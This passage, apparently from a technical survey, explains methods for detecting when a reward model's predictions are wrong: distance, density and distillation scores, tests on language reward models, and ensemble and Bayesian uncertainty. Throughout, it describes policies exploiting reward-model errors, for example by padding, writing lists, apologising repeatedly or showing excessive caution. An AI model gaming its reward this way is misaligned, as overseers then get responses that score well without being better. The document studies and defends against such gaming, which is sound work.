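Novelty scores measure how much a new input differs from the inputs the reward model was trained on, using distance, density, or the error of a second network trained on the same inputs. Unlike a PU classifier, they don't require a class prior, which the user has no reliable way to choose. They also don't use the ratings, so they detect wrong predictions only to the extent that the reward model makes its errors on inputs unlike its training data.

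### Mahalanobis distance

The crudest summary of a dataset is its centre and its spread. Mahalanobis distance uses these two things and nothing else. For an input x, its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Moving an input away from the mean by 1 adds 0.01 to D² along the first feature and 100 along the second. A small change therefore raises D² a lot if the training data hardly varied in that direction. This helps catch subtle exploits, but it also causes false alarms over slight changes in lighting.

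If the training inputs have d features and follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and the designer can look up a threshold in a table. In the 0-to-10 example, the labelled positions 0 to 4 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so D² = (x − 2)²/2. The density column is for a score described below.

| Position | D² | Kernel density, h = 1 | Reward prediction |
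|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.198 | right |
| 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.140 | right |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.060 | right |
| 6 | 8 | 0.012 | wrong |
| 10 | 32 | about 10⁻⁹ | wrong |

The 95% cut-off for a single feature is 3.84. It flags every delusion, but it also wrongly flags position 5, the agent's best option. The 99% cut-off, 6.63, happens to flag every delusion and nothing else. The 95% cut-off does the same if the designer divides by four instead of five when estimating the variance, as statisticians often do with small samples. The variance is then 2.5, and position 5 scores only 3.6. The percentage controls how often the test flags ordinary training inputs and is unrelated to where the reward model starts to fail.

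The Gaussian assumption can also rank inputs wrongly, which is worse than misplacing a threshold. Suppose raters had labelled positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 instead. The mean is 5, so position 5 scores zero, lower than any labelled position, although no position between 0 and 10 is farther from the labelled ones. Labelled data that covers several kinds of behaviour, such as a robot reaching and stacking, can easily have a gap in the middle like this. The usual remedy is to fit a separate mean to each cluster.

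With many features, the covariance Σ becomes hard to estimate. For 512 features, it contains 131,328 distinct numbers. If there are fewer training inputs than features, Σ has no inverse. Designers then add a small constant to its diagonal or reduce the number of features first, and both choices affect which inputs look unusual.

### Density and reconstruction error

Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. It places a small bump on every training input and adds the bumps up. In one dimension, with n inputs and Gaussian bumps of width h,

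p(x) = (1 / (nh√(2π))) Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²)

A low density marks an unfamiliar input. The method works well when the data form separate clusters, but the densities depend heavily on the width h. In the example, position 5 has a bit less than half the density of position 4 with h = 1, and about 1/260 of it with h = 0.3. The order of the positions is the same for both widths, so the AUROC is too, but a threshold chosen for one width won't work for the other.

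Laskey objects that the data needed for density estimation can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which rules out plain density estimation for camera images. Density also measures how often the raters saw something, not quite how well the reward model learned it. A dull stretch of a task may account for half the labels, while the model may need only a few labels to learn a rare event with an obvious rating.

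A support estimate tries to ignore frequency and only mark the region that the data reach. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, describe a version based on principal component analysis. It maps each input to a point φ(x) in a high-dimensional space, as the one-class SVM does, finds the m directions in which the training points vary most, and measures how much of φ(x) lies outside them:

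score(x) = k(x, x) − K_xᵀ K_m⁺ K_x

K_x is the list of similarities between x and the training inputs. K_m is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs, reduced to its m leading directions, and the plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, an input unlike anything in the data has similarities close to zero, so its score is close to 1. If the kernel is suitable and m grows with the amount of data, the region of near-zero scores converges to the true support of the data distribution.

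An autoencoder does something similar with a neural network. An encoder e compresses the input x to a few numbers, a decoder d tries to rebuild x from them, and the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − d(e(x))‖². This score can miss unfamiliar inputs, because a network can often rebuild kinds of input it wasn't trained on. For example, if all the training inputs lie on a straight line, a linear autoencoder learns the line and then rebuilds any other point on it perfectly, however distant. In the 0-to-10 example, the input is a single number, so a network that learns to copy it has zero error at position 10.

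Reconstruction error is also harder to use on images, because it is summed over pixels and a small object covers few of them. When the gripper left the camera's view in Xu and Denil's lifting task, the image showed mostly an ordinary table. An autoencoder might well reconstruct that image more accurately than a cluttered one from the training set.

### Imitating a fixed network

Random network distillation (RND) trains a network on an arbitrary task instead of on rebuilding the input. Burda and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to encourage agents to explore. The designer freezes a target network with random weights, then trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The novelty score is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. It should be higher on unfamiliar inputs because the predictor has learned to match the target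 only on inputs like those it was trained on.

Networks often generalise, so it isn't obvious why the predictor should be wrong on inputs unlike its training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proves a result for simplified networks in which only the first layer learns. Suppose the training inputs all lie in some subspace V. Each training step changes the weights by multiples of the training inputs, so it never changes them in directions perpendicular to V. In those directions the predictor keeps its random starting weights, which differ from the target's, so their outputs disagree. The error is roughly proportional to the squared length of the part of the input perpendicular to V.

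The theorem also shows how the method can fail. In the 0-to-10 example, positions 0 to 4 already span the whole line, so no position lies outside their span. A linear predictor that matches a linear target on those positions also matches it at position 10, and the score is zero everywhere. Real networks are not linear and would probably disagree at 10, but nobody can say in advance by how much. To show that the penalty improves selection, Yu and colleagues also assume that the learned and true rewards agree exactly inside V, which equates unfamiliarity with error.

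Wang and colleagues find in their kernel analysis that the prediction error is zero for every input on the support, but can also be zero off the support if the target function does not respond to what is new about the input. They therefore average the squared error over several random targets, or use one target with many outputs, so that at least some targets or outputs respond. The error would also be zero everywhere if the predictor were capable enough to recover the target's weights exactly, but Wang and colleagues did not see this happen with ordinary gradient training.

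Experiments with RND as a detector in control tasks have given conflicting results, some of them as a penalty on value estimates.

### Why a likelihood can be high on unfamiliar inputs

Some deep generative models compute an explicit likelihood for any image, so a designer hoping to avoid the limits of kernel density estimation could train one on the reward model's training inputs and flag any input it assigns a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on.

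The geometry of high-dimensional space is part of the explanation. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 independent features, D² averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The mean has D² = 0 and the highest density, yet a random sample almost never lands near it. A detector that flags only low densities, or only large distances, therefore scores the mean as the most familiar input possible. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that images of house numbers, which are smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10 photographs, sit inside the region the photographs occupy, nearer the centre.

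Later work found further causes. Ren and colleagues (2019) showed that the background of an image can dominate its likelihood, and proposed dividing that likelihood by the one from a second model that captures only background. Serrà and colleagues (2020) found that simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever their content, and corrected for this using the size of the compressed image file. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that normalizing flows, one family of models, fail because they learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which most natural images share. These models detected unfamiliar images much better when given features from a pretrained network.

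### Choosing what to measure

Any of these formulas can take as input the raw state, the state together with the action, or activations from inside the reward model, and the choice of input can matter more than the choice of formula.

A score on the raw state changes with everything in the observation, including things that have nothing to do with the reward, such as the new block shapes in Xu and Denil's lifting test. It also doesn't depend on the action. A car entering a familiar bend is in a familiar state even if the policy is about to steer into the wall, so a value predictor, or a reward model that scores actions, needs a detector that takes both the state and the action. The designer then has to choose how to scale one relative to the other, because an image may have thousands of numbers and an action only seven, and a plain distance would then hardly change with the action.

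Using the reward model's activations as the detector's input can discard irrelevant detail, since the model has already learned to ignore some of it. But the detector then also misses any relevant detail that the model ignores. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer, so that the predicted reward is g(h(x)) for some function g. If a good state and a delusion have the same activations, the model gives them the same reward, and any detector that works from h gives them the same score. For example, suppose a reward model for lifting has learned to track only the height of the gripper. Neither the model nor its detector can then distinguish a gripper holding the banana from an empty one at the same height. Earlier layers keep more of the relevant detail, but also more of the irrelevant detail.

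### Paying the agent for familiarity

If unfamiliar states are suspect, a designer could drop the reward model and reward the agent for staying in familiar ones. This makes sense when the data are expert demonstrations, because the familiar states are then the ones the expert visited.

Wang and colleagues begin with an idealised case. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, there are finitely many actions, and the reward is 1 for any state-action pair on the expert's support and 0 for any other. An agent that maximises this reward copies the expert exactly. With continuous actions, random exploration would almost never hit the right action, so a reward that is zero everywhere else gives the agent nothing to learn from. Their method, Random Expert Distillation, uses a graded score instead. It trains an RND predictor on the expert's state-action pairs and sets

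r(s, a) = exp(−σ₁ L(s, a))

where L is the prediction error and σ₁ is a constant that keeps the reward near 1 on most of the demonstrations. The reward function never changes during training, unlike the classifier in GAIL, which has to keep up with the agent. Wang and colleagues report performance comparable to or better than existing imitation methods, including in a driving task. For tasks that can end in something like a crash, they add a separate rule about the reward for terminal states. They also note that an expert who behaves randomly might cover the whole space, in which case a perfect support estimate would be flat and useless.

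Suppose an expert in the 0-to-10 example walks from 0 to 4 and stops. A support reward based on position alone is the same at 0 as at 4, so the agent has no reason to move. A support reward based on position and action together favors moving right at positions 0 to 3 and stopping at 4, which reproduces the expert's behavior. It never rewards reaching position 5. When the reward is a familiarity score, wrongly flagging an input as unfamiliar makes the reward for that input wrong.

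Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, reward the agent for going where the expert often went. They use the successor representation, which describes a state and action by what tends to follow them. Let φ(s, a) be a list of features. The representation M adds up the features the expert can expect to meet from that point on, with a discount for later ones:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[M(s′, a′)]

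Here s′ and a′ are the expert's next state and action. The equation has the same form as the one for a value predictor, so M can be learned in the same way. The reward is the length of the vector M(s, a). The features come from a network that encodes the state, scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, with the action appended.

M is also a learned prediction, so it can extrapolate as badly as a reward model. To counter this, Azad and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the expert's states and actions and train the network to give the noisy copies a lower reward. The target for each copy is the original reward times exp(−δ/σ²), where δ is the copy's distance from the original, measured on the features and action. In a toy maze, this greatly reduced the spurious rewards away from the expert's path. On a simulated robot hand that moves a ball, it also made the reward for corrupted demonstrations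 fall much faster with the amount of corruption. These checks test how the reward changes with distance from the demonstrations, not how accurate it is, but Azad and colleagues also trained policies and found them competitive with agents that had the true rewards. Because the noise is small, the correction works mainly close to the demonstrations, and nothing in the training keeps the reward low far from them.

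### Tests on language reward models

A reward model for language scores a response to a prompt. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one early detector for such models. They took a reward model that had learned from comparisons of English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Their detector was the energy score, borrowed from image classification, which needs only the model's two outputs r₀ and r₁ for a pair of responses:

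S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

A higher value is supposed to mean a less familiar pair.

| Translated part | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC for detecting the translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 0.63 |
| Responses | 65.7% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.77 |

The AUROC figures measure only how well the score separates translated text from English. LeVine and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy under the same shifts, but did not test whether the flagged pairs were the ones the model misjudged. Even a score that detected translation perfectly would have detected errors poorly, because the model still ranked almost two-thirds of the fully translated pairs correctly.

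For anyone worried about reward delusions, a worse defect of the energy score is that it falls as the predicted rewards rise. A pair of responses with rewards of 2 and 1 has S = −2.3. If one response instead exploits a loophole and gets a reward of 10, S is about −10, so the pair with the exploit looks more familiar. The score also depends on the zero point of the rewards, which is arbitrary when the model is trained on comparisons and can differ between prompts. This may be one reason the score detected unfamiliar prompts so weakly.

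In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) detect outliers using the reward model's internal activations. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an information bottleneck, a layer trained to keep information that predicts the rater's preference and penalised for keeping anything else about the text. They record this layer's output for responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, compute the mean and covariance, and then measure the Mahalanobis distance of the trained policy's responses from that distribution. A response counts as an outlier if a chi-squared test gives it a probability below a threshold such as 1%. Because real activations are not Gaussian, they first filter the reference responses so that the remaining activations are closer to Gaussian.

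To see whether outliers were bad responses, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label responses that showed common symptoms of reward hacking: excessive caution, straying from the question, and padding or repetition. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the labelled responses lay much further out than the rest. In the setting where they also tried plain Euclidean distance, the two groups overlapped heavily. The choice of features mattered even more than the choice of distance. In the activations of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and they recommend their test only for InfoRM.

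This is closer to a test of error than LeVine's, but it still uses a proxy. GPT-4 judged whether a response looked hacked, not whether the reward model had overrated it, and a reward model could correctly give a low score to a rambling answer that looks hacked. The distance is also measured from the old policy's behaviour rather than the reward model's training data, so it grows even when a policy improves in some new way. Still, lowering the reward in proportion to this distance during training helped. With Llama2-7B on prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 16%, and the rest were ties.

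Yu and colleagues apply a distillation score to best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. A larger N gives the reward model more good answers to choose from, but also more chances to pick one that it overrates. Their method, caution, trains a predictor on typical responses from the language model to reproduce the reward model's hidden activations instead of the outputs of a random network. It then subtracts the predictor's squared error, times a weight λ, from the reward.

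The predictor was trained on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

| Rule for picking the response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Lowest prediction error only | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
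| Reward minus penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

The penalty limits the damage from a large N. But on the two harder benchmarks, the best rule is to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response. Detecting bad reward predictions should not help when the reward isn't used, so the penalty must also be doing something else. Yu and colleagues partly explain this by noting that typical responses put the final answer in the required format, so choosing them filters out responses that don't. They measured whether the selected answer was correct, which shows that the penalty is useful but not how often it flags a wrong reward.

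Two of their comparisons bear on how to build such a detector. The best final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the predictor was trained to match the reward model's activations and 74.9% when it was trained to match a random network's outputs, so the choice of features again made a large difference. A bigger predictor reproduced the activations about twice as accurately but gave slightly worse selection, apparently because it had also become good at predicting the activations of unfamiliar responses.

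*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test against reward error. Its detector works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A network learns β(a|s), the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if this probability is above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. The same network has a second output that predicts the reward, so the detector adds little computation.

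Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy produced during training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The learned reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Lack of support therefore predicts error. However, these figures are averages over training, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may come from the policy having had longer to find the reward model's mistakes.

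The signal is rather weak at detecting errors in single comparisons. If half the pairs are unsupported and the detector flags all of them, it catches 63% of the wrong judgements but also flags 43% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.60. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because two responses of nearly equal quality are hard to rank even when they resemble the training data.

Dai and colleagues' training method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), uses the flag to change the value predictor. It updates the values of supported tokens as usual but gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward the model can give and γ is the discount factor, so the policy learns to avoid them. They prove that once the policy uses only supported tokens, the penalty does not change those tokens' values. Mahalanobis and distillation penalties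 have no such guarantee, because they lower the score of almost every response.

A language model's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the designer has to replace the zero in the definition with a small cut-off. A rule that flags a response for a single token below the cut-off is sensitive to that choice. If an ordinary token has a 0.1% chance of falling below it, a 500-token response has a 39% chance of containing at least one such token. The rule can also miss an exploit whose parts are each ordinary. In the policy that learned to apologise more and more, each further apology may have been a likely continuation of the text before it.

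## Measuring the reward model's own uncertainty with ensembles and Bayesian methods

A novelty score measures how far an input is from the training data, but not how well the ratings determine the reward model's prediction there. Uncertainty methods try to measure this directly, as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the ratings themselves. If 60% of raters prefer the better of two summaries and 40% the worse, more ratings will give a more precise estimate of that split but won't make the next rating predictable.

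Ensemble methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their predictions. Bayesian methods usually train one model and calculate how much its parameters could vary while still fitting the labels.

### Why models with the same labels diverge elsewhere

In the 0-to-10 example, the labels at positions 0 to 4 fit every function of the form

r(x) = x + a·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

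The product is zero at each labelled position, so the labels do not constrain a. Suppose five models learn functions of this form, with a = −0.0002, −0.0001, 0, 0.0001 and 0.0002.

| Position | Lowest and highest prediction | Standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | no spread | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| 5 | 4.98 to 5.02 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.86 to 6.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 | 6.50 to 7.50 | 0.36 | 0 |
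| 8 | 6.66 to 9.34 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 9 | 5.98 to 12.02 | 2.14 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.95 to 16.05 | 4.28 | 0 |

The standard deviation ranks every delusion above every accurate prediction, so its AUROC is 1. But it is a poor measure of how large the error is. At position 6, the models' predictions differ by about 0.1 and are all wrong by about 6. This is because the spread depends on how much the five functions bend, while the true reward drops for unrelated reasons. An agent that maximises the lowest of the five predictions avoids position 10, where the predictions differ most, but goes to position 8, where the lowest prediction is 6.66 and the true reward is still 0.

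### Making the members differ

An ensemble is useful only if its members can differ where data is missing. The easiest way to make them differ is to train each one with a different random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained language model on the same comparisons. The seed set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a reward.

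Designers can also train each ensemble member on different data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so each member trained on about half the dataset. Training on less data makes each member worse, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data.

The option that takes the most compute is to repeat the pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. But when one model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also scored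 that response highly, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Given 16 responses, two models from different runs disagreed about which was best more than half the time.

These methods take a lot of compute when the reward model is large, so many designers share one base model and train several small heads on its features. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses a loss that keeps each head near its own random starting weights, because otherwise the heads could converge on the same function. Other designs train a separate low-rank adapter for each ensemble member, which is a small set of extra weights spread through the base model's layers. Others use one network and switch off random parts of it at prediction time. If the base model gives a good state and a delusion the same features, separate heads cannot tell them apart, and neither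 can a detector that works from the reward model's activations.

Comparison data leaves the zero point of the rewards arbitrary, so two ensemble members with identical preferences might differ by 10 points on every response. Their variance would be 25 even though they agree on which responses are better. Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls the rewards towards zero. Gleave and Irving instead measure the variance across members in the predicted probability that one response beats the other, which does not depend on the zero point.

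### Combining the predictions

Coste and colleagues test three rules for turning k predictions R₁ to R_k into one reward:

- the mean, μ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ², where σ² = (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − μ)²

Suppose five ensemble members predict rewards of 9, 3, 5, 1 and 7. The mean is 5. The squared deviations are 16, 4, 0, 16 and 4, so the variance is 40/5 = 8. With λ = 0.5, the penalised reward is 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, the same as the minimum prediction. Some software divides by four instead of five, which gives a variance of 10 and a penalised reward of 0.

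Taking the mean gives little protection because one member's large overestimate can pull the average up. Taking the minimum avoids overestimating a response as long as at least one member does not overestimate it, but a single member's underestimate is then enough to give a good response a low score. The variance rule can score a response lower than any member does, as it does here with λ = 1, where the mean minus the variance is 5 − 8 = −3.

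Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of predictions with a worse one. The adversary pays for the change at a price β, in proportion to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The worst average reward the adversary can achieve, once it has paid, is

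r̃ = −β log( (1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β) )

If β is very large, changes cost too much and r̃ is the mean. If β is close to zero, changes are free and r̃ is the minimum. If the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The five predictions above give these values:

| β | r̃ from the full formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
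| 10 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | −3.00 |

The full formula never goes below the lowest prediction. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the full formula reacts strongly to a single low prediction when β is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, and they put its relative error at about 71% with five members and Gaussian predictions.

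Hahami and colleagues also recommend using the KL penalty's coefficient as β, so that λ no longer needs tuning, but this is harder to accept. Language-model training usually includes the KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving away from its initial behaviour. They say that the two coefficients serve different purposes and that they equate them for simplicity. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1. With their usual KL coefficient of 0.01, the suggested rule would give λ = 50, which is 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, and they report no experiments that would settle whether it is.

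The derivation also shows that we lower uncertain rewards because we expect the policy to exploit errors, not because of uncertainty alone. A different Bayesian argument, with no adversary, gives the same formula but with both minus signs changed to plus signs, so uncertainty raises the reward.

### Errors that every member shares

No rule for combining predictions helps if the members agree on a wrong answer. In the 0-to-10 example, suppose each member fits a straight line by least squares. The labels lie exactly on the line r = x, so every member learns that line, whatever its seed. Training the members on different subsets doesn't help, because any two labels determine the same line. All the members predict 10 at position 10, so their disagreement is zero and the mean and minimum are both 10.

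Real ensembles usually fall between full agreement and independence. Write each member's error as eᵢ = c + uᵢ, where c is an error that all members share and uᵢ is the member's own, with all of these independent. Suppose each error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The shared part then has variance 0.6 and each separate part has variance 0.4. Averaging n members leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the separate part by n:

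variance of the mean's error = 0.6 + 0.4/n

With five members this is 0.68, and with a hundred it is 0.604. Adding more members cannot bring it below 0.6. Disagreement between members does not include c, which contributes the largest part of the error, because subtracting the mean from each prediction removes it. The expected variance between members is therefore only 0.4, or 0.32 if the calculation divides by five instead of four.

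*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the general formula. For J members whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the mean's error has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent members that would do equally well. The five members in the example are equivalent to 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent members, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.7.

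Disagreement can be a worse detector of errors than these averages suggest. If the errors are Gaussian and have the same variances at every input, the spread of the predictions is independent of the error of their mean, so disagreement would have an AUROC of 0.5. Disagreement can find errors only if the variances differ between inputs in such a way that the members' separate errors tend to be large where the total error is large. It worked in the table of five functions above because both the separate errors and the total error were larger outside the labelled region.

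More careful processing of the predictions would not reveal an error that all the members share. If all five members predict 10 at position 10, the true reward could be 10, or it could be 0 with every member wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding a quantity to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the predictions unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires either outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks answers, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

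Outside evidence has its own errors. If a tester measures the members against ratings that contain independent noise of variance 0.3, the same noise enters every member's measured error and looks like an error the members share. The mean in the example would then appear to have an error variance of 0.98 instead of 0.68, and the disagreement between members would not change. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two sources of ratings with independent errors, but such sources are hard to find.

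They also tested five real reward models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, where a program can check the answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the ensemble picked one. On 120 test problems, the mean of the five models picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the single model that had seemed best beforehand. The minimum and the penalised mean both scored 10.8%, but the data could not distinguish any rule from the plain mean. A selector that found a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 36.7%, so the mean missed nearly three-quarters of the problems that had a correct answer. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, which made this an unusually hard test of selection.

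### Two verdicts on ensembles for language models

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles with a cautious rule practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-N selection. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters, both to label the comparisons for training much smaller reward models and to score the final responses. In half the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters.

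With up to 12,500 responses to choose from, the three ensemble rules improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean overoptimised when labels were noisy.

They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models at the time. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained against their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean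 was evidently moving towards responses on which the members disagreed.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They used human comparisons for summaries and for a helpful assistant, and added a third task that rewarded factual consistency. For summaries, with the largest reward models, best-of-N responses chosen by a single reward model beat the initial policy's responses 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds and 90% with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds, both averaging their members' scores. A larger reward model judged these comparisons.

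About 8% of the assistant responses in the human preference data were lists, among both preferred and rejected responses. After a policy was trained against an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of its responses were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

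The source of the labels is a more likely explanation for the different verdicts than the way the ensemble members were made. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which is the weaker of the two methods that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, so that difference should have made Coste's results worse. In a synthetic experiment, the gold model defines the true reward. If it scores long answers higher, a policy that writes longer and longer answers is improving by definition. Random label flips make the reward models less accurate, but they don't give them all a shared bias toward lists or length, as human comparisons can.

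Another result from Eisenstein and colleagues supports this explanation. The same responses showed less reward hacking when scored by their larger reward model, which was trained on the same human data as the ensemble, than when judged by PaLM 2, a language model that was given a written prompt and had never seen that data. A judge trained on the ensemble's data can share its mistakes and so miss some of the hacking.

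The two groups' experimental results agree more than their conclusions do. Neither group found that an ensemble alone stopped overoptimisation in PPO, but both found that it usually did better than a single reward model. Their results differ on using the lowest reward in the ensemble, which worked well for Coste and colleagues but was generally worse than the other rules for Eisenstein and colleagues.

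### Testing disagreement against error

Averaging alone reduces error, so a better policy does not prove that disagreement marks wrong predictions. Gleave and Irving tested disagreement more directly, beginning with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which comparisons people label. If disagreement shows where the reward model has most to learn, choosing comparisons by disagreement should produce an accurate model from fewer labels. They drew 16 comparisons of summaries at a time from a large set, labelled the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and repeated until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

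One possible cause of that failure is that all the comparisons were about equally informative, in which case no method could have beaten random choice. To rule this out, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with labels sampled from the oracle, so that they could measure the ensemble's true error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose modestly with more members and larger models, but was at most 0.36. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so even in the best case disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in how the errors ranked.

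The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, raters preferred it about 70% of the time. An ensemble can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at detecting individual errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Earlier work by Christiano and colleagues on Atari games and simulated robots used networks that did not start from a shared language model. By Gleave and Irving's count, choosing queries by disagreement helped in about three-quarters of those tasks.

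*RewardUQ* compares newer methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. Each method gives every response a reward and an uncertainty, which together define an interval around the reward. A preference between two responses counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The study trained reward models on three preference datasets, using base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs with known preferences.

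The Bayesian final layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads after training on one of the datasets. The size and prior training of the base model mattered more than the choice of method. Ensembles of heads and Bayesian final layers both worked much better on a base model already trained on 26 million comparisons than on a general-purpose one.

Part of that pattern may come from the scoring. *RewardUQ* ranks models by a score that combines how often the model is confident and right with how often it is confident and wrong. A parameter α sets how much the reward model's accuracy counts. With α = 0, the score equals the share of wrong preferences flagged minus the share of right ones flagged, which is a fair measure of a detector. With the study's α = 0.2, a detector that flags half of all pairs at random scores 0.20 on a reward model with 80% accuracy and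 0.31 on one with 90% accuracy. A better base model can therefore raise the score even if the uncertainty estimate is useless. The test pairs also did not come from a policy trained against the reward model, so the ranking is weak evidence of behaviour under optimisation.

### Bayesian estimates from a single model

A Bayesian reward model starts with a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it with the labels to get a posterior, which gives more probability to parameters that fit the labels better. Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameters and treats the posterior as a Gaussian around them. The Gaussian is narrow where the loss rises steeply on either side, because the labels determine the parameter well there, and wide where the loss is nearly flat.

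The simplest version keeps the base model fixed and applies this to a linear final layer, so that the reward is θᵀz for a response with features z. For comparisons between preferred responses with features z⁺ and rejected ones with features z⁻, the curvature and the uncertainty are

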